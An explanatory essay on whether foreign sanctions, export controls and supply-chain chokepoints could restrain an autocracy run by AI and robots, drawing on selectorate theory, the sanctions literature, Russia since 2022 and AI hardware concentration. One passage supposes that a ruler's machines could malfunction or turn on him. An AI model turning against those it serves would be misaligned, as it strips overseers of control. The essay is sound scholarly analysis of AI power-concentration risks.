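# Foreign pressure and interstate rivalry as limits on an automated autocracy

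## What is an automated autocracy, and why might only foreign states be able to check it?

An automated autocracy is a regime whose ruler can repress, administer, produce and fight with machines, and so does not need broad human cooperation at home. No such regime exists. The idea comes from writing on advanced artificial intelligence, but it rests on the much older observation that a ruler can do very little alone. People have to carry the rifles, keep the tax registers and run the power stations, and any of them might refuse. The domestic check is the restraint that needing their cooperation places on a ruler. It works through strikes, desertion and rebellion, and also when a ruler drops a plan because the army would not accept it.

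If machines do those jobs, the ruler loses little or nothing when the population refuses to do them. Other states, with their own armies and factories, are then the obvious remaining restraint. An external limit is anything they do, or could do, that restricts what the ruler can do or how long the regime lasts. It could be an embargo, a threat of war, an invasion, or perhaps even the example of a richer and freer neighbour.

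### Why rulers have needed people

Building a support coalition is the key to an individual autocrat's survival, according to Egorov and Sonin (2024). But the most useful supporters are also the most dangerous, since a general who can win a war can also stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to pick loyal mediocrities. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) writes that the resulting state governs badly and copes poorly with crises. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence tradeoff.

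Insiders who can restrain a ruler do not necessarily act on the population's behalf, and they can push the ruler towards repression as well as away from it. An analysis in Fortune (2026) of autocracies that opened their economies and then became more violent blames party officials and officers who saw reform as a threat to their position. Where such elites are strong, a dictator who alienates them risks a coup.

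Ordinary people matter too, though less directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence to AI by small steps, argues that states look after their citizens largely because they depend on them, and that even a totalitarian state needs humans to staff its security apparatus. The paper compares a state that no longer depends on its citizens to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can be more indifferent to its people. The comparison holds only partly, because an oil-rich dictator can do without taxes but still has to keep an army happy.

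### The winning coalition

Selectorate theory models this dependence. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe any political system by two numbers, the size of its selectorate (*S*) and the size of its winning coalition (*W*). The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as voters in a democracy or holders of party membership or military rank in a dictatorship. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader must keep to stay in power.

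In each round of the game, the leader has resources *R*. She buys an amount *x* of public goods, which benefit everybody, at a price *p*, and gives private goods worth *g* to each of the *W* members of her coalition. She spends *px + Wg* in total and keeps the rest. A challenger then makes a rival offer. The leader falls only if fewer than *W* members of her coalition stick with her and at least *W* members of the challenger's coalition choose him.

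An example in the paper shows why the size of the coalition matters. Suppose the leader has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. With a coalition of 10, she can offer each member up to $100 in private favours, which is worth far more to them than the public good. With a coalition of 100, she can offer only $10 each, and her supporters would rather have the public good. The two options are worth the same to a coalition of 50, and with a smaller one, private favours are the better way to hold on to power.

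Supporters' loyalty depends on the ratio *W/S*. A supporter who defects may be left out of the challenger's coalition after the challenger wins, and in equilibrium the chance of being included is *W/S*. If a dictator needs 10 supporters (*W*) out of a possible 10,000 (*S*), a defector has a one in a thousand chance of continued favours, so supporters will probably stay loyal.

The model doesn't include machines, but its rules still determine what happens when *W* falls. As machines replace generals, police chiefs and ministers, the leader has fewer people to pay and keeps more of *R* for herself. If the last essential supporter is replaced too, *W* is zero. Removing her requires that fewer than *W* people support her, which is then impossible. She provides public goods only if she wants to. The game has *S* + 2 players (the selectorate, the leader and the challenger) and no foreign states,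 so anything that could still remove her has to come from outside the model.

Rulers also lose a reason to reform when they no longer have cause to fear an uprising. In a talk published as Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that leaders always prefer a smaller coalition, but that one who sees a mass uprising coming may do better by enlarging it, and he gave Jerry Rawlings in Ghana as an example.

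By the model's logic, a half-automated regime, where *W* has not yet fallen to zero, could be more exposed to its few remaining insiders than a party dictatorship is to its thousands of interchangeable officials. Suppose a regime depends on ten engineers who control its AI systems, and only fifteen people in the country could do the work. *W* is only ten, but *W/S* is two thirds, so a defector can be fairly confident of a job under the next ruler.

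*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use for autocracies, objects that the two groups are hard to identify where no meaningful institutions govern the transfer of power, and that existing measures of their size are flawed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found omitted variable bias in the statistics behind the claim that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects. These objections seriously weaken any precise forecast of how much worse a government behaves as its coalition shrinks from a thousand people to a hundred. They weaken the limiting case much less, because it assumes only that a ruler has no reason to buy off people who cannot hurt him.

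### How far automation could go, and how far it has gone

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Even a dictator needs military personnel, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person would end that dependence. A ruler might still need human allies to take power, but could replace even the closest of them afterwards. Strikes would lose their force because AI workers could fill the empty posts. Revenue could come from taxing AI companies rather than citizens, with effects like those of oil revenue. The argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers.

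Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Magee quotes, he writes that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive current autocracies can be.

Under full automation, a ruler could lose every human helper and keep ruling. Under partial automation, machines do some of the work, but the rest depends on people who could still weaken the ruler by refusing to do it. Partial automation may be enough to seize power. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Keeping power requires more, because someone or something must also run the power grid and harvest crops, and a few battalions, human or robotic, are not enough for that.

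Rulers can also weaken the domestic check without replacing anyone. Gunitsky, writing about joint work with the security expert Bruce Schneier, distinguishes substitution from monitoring, in which the henchmen keep their jobs but software flags any official whose spending or meeting schedule changes. The ruler then doesn't need informants, who have interests of their own, to report such changes. Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials who work slowly, leak or refuse are a quiet safeguard that this kind of surveillance could root out. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), however, argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, so a ruler who relies on it may get less control than he expects.

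Regimes in 2026 use AI a good deal to monitor people but very little to replace their own staff, and they are far from being able to dismiss their police. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from first idea to current use, among them China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Russia's Sfera, Israel's Lavender and the facial-recognition vans of British police. People still build, administer and use all six, but they act as a check only if they are prepared to refuse. The study found users in both democracies and autocracies who complied so weakly with the rules that human oversight became meaningless. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, from October 2026, also finds states of both kinds expanding surveillance to control whole populations or particular groups, such as journalists.

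### What has ended regimes in the past

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what could still bring down a ruler who had achieved full automation. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and consider four reasons why governments have not lasted.

One check on an autocracy is internal rebellion, which can take two forms. In the first, essential supporters, such as the army, launch a coup or stand aside while others do. Automation removes this possibility if the AI systems share the regime's goals. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters fight them throughout, which becomes implausible once the gap in power between the regime and the rebels is wide enough.

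Ageing and death also limit autocrats, though the evidence on how much is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would give the average dictator only about four more years in power. AI systems need not die, and could keep pursuing a ruler's goals after his death. But if a robot army obeys one man and he has made no arrangement for his death, the regime will still face a succession crisis.

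Social and technological change has also unseated governments, because new techniques favour new values and new groups. The printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such change to stop threatening a government once one coalition is so dominant that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it. An autocracy with strong rivals would still be at risk, because a rival may get the better technology first.

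That leaves foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. The authors set this threat aside only for a highly unified world, such as one with a world government. Their central claim also makes an exception for outside intervention, since it holds that AI-run institutions could pursue their goals faithfully "until an external source stops them" or until those goals require them to stop. In a world of many states, foreign intervention is therefore the main threat left on the list.

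Foreign states are not quite the only possible check on an automated autocracy, since the ruler's machines could also malfunction or turn on him. Outsiders cannot plan on that, however, and it might give power to the machines rather than to the population. The paper considers what is feasible rather than what is likely, and it expresses less confidence that AI systems can be given the right goals and kept from drifting than in the rest of its argument. It also notes uncertainty about hacking, which might do more damage where power is centralised.

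*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a similar list of forces that brought down past totalitarian regimes: external competition, internal resistance and failed succession. Its examples of the first are Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, all of which lost wars. All four had also attacked their neighbours, so they are good evidence that aggression can bring a regime down from outside, but much weaker evidence that cruelty at home will. The guide adds that a state with far better AI than its rivals might escape external competition too, by conquering or threatening them.

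Foreign societies have sometimes influenced autocracies by example rather than by force. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system when they saw richer and happier societies abroad. This external influence could limit the regime because the regime needed those members. An automated autocracy would not need such people, so their loss of faith would not limit it.

### What an external limit might achieve

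Foreign states could try to restrain the ruler's conduct abroad (by stopping an invasion, for example), improve the treatment of his subjects, or end the regime. The domestic check can serve all three aims, often through the same people: conscripts who refuse to march on a neighbour, police who refuse to fire on a crowd, or a garrison that lets rebels through. Foreign pressure can much more easily achieve one aim without the others. North Korea has not launched another full-scale invasion of the South since the 1953 armistice, but the Kim dynasty is still in power and its subjects are still among the most repressed people in the world. Anyone who says that other states could "check" an automated autocracy should therefore say which aim they mean.

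Foreign states can also apply the pressure in two ways. Punishment means hurting the target until it gives in, and denial means taking away its means of carrying on. Suppose a ruler has sent troops across a strait into a neighbour's province. A foreign navy would be using punishment if it blockaded his main commercial ports until he withdrew. He could keep the troops there, but he would lose trade for as long as they stayed. The navy would be using denial if it sank the ships that carry their ammunition, because the troops would soon be unable to fight, whatever he decided.

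The difference between punishment and denial matters more than usual in an automated autocracy. Punishment works only if it hurts someone who can change the policy. In a human-run autocracy, the pressure often comes through officers, businessmen or crowds whom the ruler cannot ignore, and the usual theory of sanctions relies on this. Automation lets the ruler ignore them, so punishment has to threaten something the ruler personally minds losing. Denial can work without changing anyone's mind inside the regime, but the regime must depend on something that outsiders can withhold or destroy, such as ammunition, which a robot army needs as much as a human one does.

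## Can economic sanctions work on a ruler who needs no domestic support?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose on another country, usually to make its leaders change course. *Economic Sanctions*, a review by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) that draws on the Global Sanctions Database, reports about 600 programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* (von Soest, 2023) notes that autocracies are prime targets, so there is plenty of evidence about sanctions on autocracies run by people.

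The word "sanctions" commonly covers both punishment and denial, which automation would affect very differently. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reserves the word for punishment, and uses the target's lost national income to measure the pressure exerted by the sender (the state imposing the sanctions). He calls denial economic warfare, in which the sender tries to weaken the target's armed forces by shrinking the economy that supports them, and measures it by lost military production. The Allies attempted both when they blockaded Germany in the First World War. By Pape's account, the blockade helped defeat the German army but produced no popular pressure on the German government, which surrendered only once its military position was hopeless.

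### Routes from an embargo to a concession

The oldest theory of how sanctions work is that shortages and lost jobs turn people against their government, which then concedes or falls. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson told an audience in Indianapolis that a boycotted nation was in sight of surrender, as Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) recall in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*.

Even extreme hardship can fail to do this. During Nigeria's civil war, the government blockaded the breakaway state of Biafra, and two million Biafrans starved, according to Pape. Biafra still held out until 200,000 Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds. Sabatini and Isard (2025) write in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that the American embargo on Cuba, in place since 1962, has led to stagnation and mass emigration rather than an uprising. According to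 Pape, such pressure can fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, because a competent administration finds substitutes for the missing goods, and because even an unpopular elite can push the losses onto its opponents.

Protest puts pressure on a ruler only if he needs people who could refuse to cooperate, and an automated autocracy would need none. It could also push more of the losses from sanctions onto the public. A human-run regime can do this only up to a point, because its soldiers' families have to buy food too. A ruler with an army of machines could let the whole population absorb the loss before he cut anything he cared about. Broad sanctions would then hurt the public without putting pressure on him.

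Senders have partly moved from broad embargoes to sanctions that often target the people around the ruler. Felbermayr and colleagues report that complete trade embargoes affected 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but less than 0.1% since 2003. Asset freezes and travel bans on named people have grown. Many of these are "Magnitsky" sanctions, named after Sergei Magnitsky, a tax lawyer who exposed $230 million of corruption in the Russian government and died in prison. Sabatini and Isard cite a Washington Post count of 36,918 sanctions that six Western senders had in place in April 2024, including every listed person and company.

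Freezing a minister's foreign bank account is meant to make him press the ruler to change course, or help to remove him. This can work only if the ruler needs the minister. Sabatini and Isard see a further weakness in sanctions against any regime, which is that those imposing them often fail to say what a listed person must do to get off the list. Someone who expects to stay on it whatever he does has little reason to turn against the ruler.

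Lost revenue can also drive away a ruler's supporters, even if no foreign government has put any of them on a sanctions list. He has less money for salaries, contracts and favours, so the people who depended on these look for someone else who can pay. This, too, works only if he has supporters who can leave.

Sanctions can weaken a state by depriving it of goods, even if nobody changes sides. Pape treats the strategic embargo, which withholds particular critical commodities to prevent or delay military improvements, as a special case of economic warfare. A tank factory without bearings stops, even if its managers are loyal or it is automated. Of the ways sanctions can work, this one depends least on people inside the regime.

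The ruler might also give in because of his own losses. This is Pape's direct route, in which the target government decides that the disputed policy isn't worth the economic harm. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to argue that sanctions would make Saddam Hussein withdraw within a year, while many political scientists doubted that economic costs would move a leader who thought the stakes were worth a war. The United States and its allies went to war before either view could be tested.

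Automation has a mixed effect on this last route. In the coalition model, a leader with no supporters to pay keeps all her revenue, so every dollar lost to sanctions leaves her less to spend on her machines or herself. In that sense, sanctions hurt her more directly. But she has much more to begin with, and nobody can remove her for being stubborn. Whether she gives in depends on how much she minds being poorer or unable to travel.

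### What the success rates count

Hufbauer and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how often sanctions work. The third edition of their study covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000. They score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and they call it a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. A somewhat successful outcome (3) to which sanctions made a modest contribution (3) therefore counts as a success. By this method, sanctions have worked in about a third of cases, a finding that has held up since the project's first results in the 1980s.

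Pape reviewed the second edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the successes. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession followed the sanctions or the threat of them, and no other explanation was more credible. Among the rest, he found that force had settled 18 cases, the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. One of the supposed successes was the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925, but the League had rejected sanctions and sent warships instead.

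Sanctions meant to destabilise a government had the highest success rate in the second edition, 11 out of 21. Pape attributes nine of those successes to force, but in seven of the nine, much of the force came from inside the country. Army officers overthrew governments in Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile with American backing, and guerrillas fought the rulers of Nicaragua and Rhodesia. Foreign armies were decisive only in Uganda, which Tanzania invaded, and in the Dominican Republic, where the Trujillo family's faction fled the threat of an American invasion.

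Even if Pape is right that force decided the outcomes, most of these cases are poor precedents for removing an automated ruler, because automation would make coups and guerrilla wars much harder to win.

Rhodesia shows how counting every regime that fell after sanctions as a success can overstate their effect. Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. But Pape argues that the sanctions had little effect on the Rhodesian economy for ten years, during which the government easily contained the guerrillas. Its position collapsed only after the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese arms.

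Most of these sanctions may have been too mild to be a fair test. Of the 40 cases that the second edition counted as successes, only six cost the target more than 5% of its national product, and many cost it almost nothing. Heavier sanctions might have done more, but two of those six cases are Biafra and wartime Germany, where Pape credits armies with the result.

Elliott, a co-author of the original study, debated Pape in the journal that had published Pape's recount, in an exchange that includes *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Baldwin, a political scientist who has long defended economic statecraft, considers whether the two sides are talking about different things. Pape quotes him as arguing that sanctions at least partly succeed if they leave the target worse off for refusing. By that standard, sanctions on an automated autocracy would at least partly succeed as soon as they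 harmed the ruler in some way. Other rulers might take note, which is a real benefit, but he could accept the harm and carry on.

The Global Sanctions Database has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, and some of its results look much better. Of 455 cases aimed at defending human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 15% in failure, and about 5% in a negotiated settlement. The rest are still in force. But these outcomes are based on the senders' public documents and announcements, and a government that is tired of an old embargo has a motive to declare victory. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution when such declarations come after many years.

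Even by this generous method, sanctions have a poor record of removing governments. Senders tried to destabilise a regime in 95 cases and often failed. Sabatini and Isard also cite a growing body of research showing that sanctions rarely bring regime change. In their own count, the most common aim is protecting democracy and human rights, which senders gave as a reason for more than 367 sanctions.

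Sanctioned countries were more likely to comply if they were politically volatile, more democratic and more equal, according to work by Caetano and others that Felbermayr and colleagues summarise. An automated autocracy would probably be none of these. Its politics might be exceptionally stable, since nobody could challenge the ruler.

All such counts may understate the power of sanctions, because a threat that works leaves no sanctions to record. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect this happened often before the 1970s, when large countries could get their way with smaller ones by threats alone. An automated ruler might also yield to a threat, but only if he expected the sanctions to hurt him, so threats depend on the same routes as sanctions.

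Time usually favours the target. In the third edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years. For attempts at regime change, the averages were 5.4 and 8.0 years. A target that survives the first years can find new suppliers and build new alliances. Another state gave the target significant help in 23% of the failures and only 11% of the successes. Such help can make sanctions fail, but Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions that drag on also give a friendly power more time to step in.

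### Which autocrats have sanctions shaken?

Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, studied whether sanctions endanger the leaders of target countries, rather than whether the targets concede. Using a large panel of countries over many years, he found that economic pressure does destabilise the leaders it targets. He also argued that coercion can succeed only if it has this effect. If so, automation that kept sanctions from threatening a ruler's hold on power would also keep them from changing his policies.

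Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010), in *Dealing with tyranny*, asked whether the effect of sanctions depends on the type of autocracy. They combined data on sanctions and authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 1997 and used survival models, which estimate how likely a leader is to lose office at a given time. They also corrected for senders not choosing their targets at random.

Sanctions made personalist dictators, who rule through their own circle rather than through a party or a military hierarchy, more likely to leave office, both by regular means and by irregular ones such as coups. In single-party and military regimes, sanctions had little effect on the leader's survival. Escribà-Folch and Wright argue that the difference arises because personalist rulers and monarchs rely heavily on foreign aid and trade taxes to fund patronage, and sanctions cut off both.

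Party and military regimes have other ways to raise money, and sanctions can make these regimes harsher. Escribà-Folch and Wright found that they respond by collecting more tax and shifting their spending towards co-opting some people and repressing others. Oechslin (2013), in *Targeting Autocrats*, seeks to explain why regimes under sanctions tend to adopt policies that make the harm to their own countries much worse. Sabatini and Isard write that broad sanctions have often concentrated wealth in the hands of the regime and its friends. In Cuba, the embargo closed off opportunities for independent entrepreneurs, who might otherwise have earned some income outside the state's control.

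It is unclear whether the ruler of an automated autocracy would respond to sanctions with more repression. He would have less reason to, since unrest would be less dangerous to him, but extra repression would be cheap and he would not have to worry that his police might refuse to carry it out. Sanctions might also not lead him to raise taxes if his revenue came from automated industries rather than households.

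Licht (2015) concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise the leaders they target. Senders may target leaders who are already in trouble, some of whom would have fallen anyway, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the effect of sanctions. When Licht allowed leaders who face threats or sanctions to have different underlying risks of losing office from those who do not, and used better data on how leaders lose office, the effect shrank considerably.

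Her result casts more doubt on Marinov's than on the comparison between types of autocracy, because Escribà-Folch and Wright had also corrected for selection. Another limitation is that their data end in 1997, when broad embargoes were more common and financial sanctions on individuals were much rarer. Sanctions probably do destabilize personalist rulers sometimes, but less often than the early studies suggested.

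### Would a ruler with nobody to pay escape?

Personalist dictators have dispensed with the party and the independent officer corps, and according to the regime-type findings they are more vulnerable to sanctions. One could infer that an automated ruler who also dispensed with his personal circle might be more vulnerable still.

The explanation Escribà-Folch and Wright give for their finding suggests the opposite. They argue that personalist rulers are vulnerable to sanctions because they must buy loyalty with outside money. A ruler who doesn't need to buy loyalty would not have this weakness, however personal his rule. The statistics can't show which reading is right, because every regime studied had supporters to pay.

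The coalition model helps separate the two cases, although its inventors did not use it for this. A leader with $1,000 to divide equally among ten essential supporters can give each $100. If sanctions cut her income to $600, each gets $60. A challenger promises to settle with the sanctioning states. If he succeeds, the sanctions will end and he will have $100 for each member of his coalition, leaving aside what he pays people during the takeover.

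If there are 10,000 possible supporters, a defector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a place in the new ruler's lasting coalition. That chance is worth ten cents, so he stays loyal even when sanctions cut his payment from $100 to $60. If the ten supporters are the AI engineers of a half-automated regime, with only fifteen candidates for their jobs, the chance is two in three and worth about $67, so an engineer who would have stayed loyal for $100 gains by defecting once he receives only $60.

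Sanctions could be most powerful when a regime is nearly automated but still depends on a few engineers who are hard to replace. Sanctions on individuals, which governments now favour, might suit this situation. But a travel ban could be the wrong tool, since outsiders may want those engineers to leave the country, and an offer of residence abroad might weaken the regime more than freezing their bank accounts.

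The example also depends on the supporters believing that sanctions would end with the leader. If they expect the sanctions to stay, the challenger also has only $600. His promise is then a two-thirds chance of $60, worth $40 on average, so the engineers remain loyal. Sabatini and Isard observe that senders add new aims to old sanctions and leave them in place for decades, which makes a challenger's promise to end them hard to believe.

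Once machines have replaced all ten, nobody inside is left to compare the two offers. The leader still loses $400, but she no longer has to share the remaining $600.

The main objection is that revenue also buys machines. Robots and data centres need electricity, spare parts and eventual replacement. If this costs $500 a year, the leader in the example can bear the sanctions and still have $100 for herself. If sanctions reduce her income to $450, some machines must stop. Lost revenue therefore still weakens the regime, but it does not strengthen a challenger, as it can when an unpaid general takes his troops to a rival.

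If sanctions left such a ruler short of money or parts, he would probably keep the machines that guard him and control the cities, and cut back on those intended for a foreign war. Controlling unarmed civilians is easier than defeating a foreign army, so he might need only a small part of his force at home. Sanctions could therefore restrain his conduct abroad long before they loosened his hold on his subjects.

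A dictator can reward human supporters with things he already controls at home, such as land, offices and confiscated companies. He cannot pay a foreign manufacturer of spare parts this way, and the manufacturer may not want his currency. Automation could therefore shift the regime's vulnerability from its total budget to its supply of foreign exchange and the willingness of foreigners to sell to it. The extent of that vulnerability depends on what the regime still has to import, and chips are the most obvious candidate.

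Denial seems more likely than punishment to work on such a ruler, but the record suggests that it is slow and rarely works alone. Hufbauer and colleagues treat attempts to impair a target's military potential as a separate category. The successful attempts lasted 6.2 years on average, longer than successes of any other kind. The sender also used other measures, such as covert action or military force, in 78% of the successes, compared with 35% of the failures. A six-year embargo may still be worthwhile against a regime that could otherwise last indefinitely, but it would do little to stop an invasion planned within the next year.

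### Russia since 2022

Russia's war in Ukraine has been an unusually hard test of sanctions. Russia is a large autocracy, and the United States, the European Union and Britain coordinated wide-ranging measures against it after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Its government is far from automated, since it conscripts citizens to fight and relies on officials and businessmen to run the economy. Every way that sanctions can produce a concession was therefore available in principle.

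Scholars expected sanctions to achieve little through pressure from the population or the elite. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, scholars agreed almost universally in 2022 that sanctions would do serious economic damage but would not make Russia leave Ukraine. Most still supported severe sanctions. In October 2025, more than three years into the full-scale war, the American government was still citing Moscow's refusal to end it as a reason for new measures.

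Sabatini and Isard see the Western sanctions as an implicit effort to inflict hardship on Russian civilians, and they find the precedents discouraging. In Russia, Iran and Venezuela, they write, broad sanctions led to assets being redistributed in ways that rewarded the regime's domestic supporters or its foreign allies. To that extent, sanctions meant to deprive the ruler of patronage gave him assets to distribute.

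The sanctions nearly ended Russia's oil sales to European countries, which had been its largest buyers. But China and India took their place. Together they bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in the first quarter of 2023, according to research by Babina and others that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. They paid less for the oil, so the new sales made up for a significant part of Russia's loss but not all of it. An automated state with oil to sell could redirect its exports in the same way, because buyers' interest in a discount does not depend on how the seller governs.

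Sabatini and Isard also credit sanctions with weakening and slowing the Russian war machine, but stress that the effect is hard to measure. This is the part of the Russian case most relevant to an automated autocracy, because it is some evidence that blocking part of a government's supplies can reduce what it can do without changing its aims. A regime that had replaced its soldiers with machines would need more components per unit of fighting power, so a similar embargo might hurt it more.

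The countries imposing such an embargo must keep updating it. A trading company in a third country can resell restricted goods, and if a government blacklists the company, its owners can set up another. Russia has also used a "shadow fleet" of tankers to move its oil and evade the restrictions. Sabatini and Isard write that from January 2025 the Trump administration stalled updates to the enforcement of sanctions on third parties. They cite a July 2025 New York Times report that the lack of new American sanctions was letting restricted goods and funds into Russia. The older restrictions were still law but had become easier to get around.

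American policy then swung back and forth, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Sanctions* (November 2026) describes. In October 2025 the administration put Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, on its main sanctions list. In September 2026 Congress passed, and Trump signed, a much tougher law named after the late senator Lindsey Graham. It authorised tariffs of up to 100% on the five largest importers of Russian oil and gas, including China and India, and of up to 500% on American imports from Russia. It also imposed sanctions on financial institutions, Russian officials and the shadow fleet.

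The part of the law aimed at importers addressed the main gap in the earlier sanctions: other countries could buy what Europe no longer did. It was never properly tested, because in October, a few weeks after signing the law, Trump used one of its provisions to waive the sanctions and tariffs in the national interest. A week before the waiver, he had announced a deal to import Russian diesel, intended to ease rising fuel prices ahead of the midterm elections. Stephen Sestanovich, a Russia specialist at the Council, called the president's approach to sanctions "incoherent".

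The episode suggests that a sanctioning country's dependence on its target can matter as much as the target's dependence on it. American voters could punish their government for expensive fuel, which gave Russia leverage over Washington. An automated autocracy would have a larger advantage of this kind, because its ruler would not need to fear his own public's reaction to prices and could wait for an election abroad.

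Trump later said that pausing the sanctions had helped to free Stephen Hubbard, an American whom the Russian authorities arrested a few months into the war. If so, sanctions relief did win a concession, but a minor one for the Kremlin. An automated ruler could easily make concessions that small, because releasing one foreign prisoner does not loosen his control over anyone else.

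## What would an automated autocracy still have to get from abroad?

No country makes everything an automated state would need. Software, chips and robots would replace the ruler's clerks, police and soldiers, and the supply chains for all three cross several borders. Cutting off these supplies would be a form of denial, which works only if the ruler needs the imports and the sellers can refuse him.

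### How trade dependence becomes power

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman explained how a state can turn unequal trade dependence into political power. A large state steers commerce towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence it has created, as Akimitsu summarises in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, which gets only 1% of its imports from that country. Stopping the trade would harm the small country far more than the neighbour, so the neighbour can demand something in return for continuing to trade.

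In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied similar reasoning to global networks, under the name "weaponized interdependence". Some networks have hubs that almost everybody must use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the most capable AI models now fit this pattern. An autocrat who ran his police on a foreign cloud service would be exposed to both effects, because the service's home government might be able to read his orders as well as stop them.

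A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can refuse everyone else. Akimitsu measures how few with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of supplier *i*. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

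A high score matters less if buyers can soon make the product themselves or use something else. For minerals they usually can't. A new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, and a new refinery faces a dominant rival that can sell below cost until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium, a metal used in chips, when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Such price cutting would be less of an obstacle for a dictator than for a private company, since he could run a refinery at a loss for as long as he had the money.

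The supplier must also be able to enforce the refusal. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Because anyone can copy software, it is much harder to withhold than a machine that only one company can build and service.

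A cheap product can still be a strong chokepoint. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds only 0.1% to that cost, but a factory that needs gallium can't make the chip without it. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in the minerals behind AI hardware is lost supply rather than higher prices. A rich autocrat could afford higher prices but couldn't buy the minerals if every seller refused.

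### Who supplies what in late 2026

Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, depends on a supply chain with several chokepoints. The American company Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, the processors that do the calculations. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most advanced packaging, which joins a processor to stacks of fast memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light.

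Akimitsu gives these figures as of July 2026, although many of them describe markets in 2024 or 2025:

| Input | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, about 86% | not available |
| Most advanced chip factories | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
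| Chip design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud services | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Leading AI models, by country | United States and China | about 5,539 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |

The index can make a market look more open than it is, because several competing firms may answer to one government. The leading AI models score only about 490 when measured by developer. A ruler whom one American company turns away can try another, but the US government can stop all of them from supplying him. He would then have to turn to Chinese suppliers, so cutting him off from AI models would work only if both governments took part.

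The United States also has some control over some foreign suppliers, because it claims the right to restrict foreign-made products that use specified American technology. One of these suppliers is ASML, a chokepoint in the Netherlands. Dubach notes in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that ASML's machines contain American technology.

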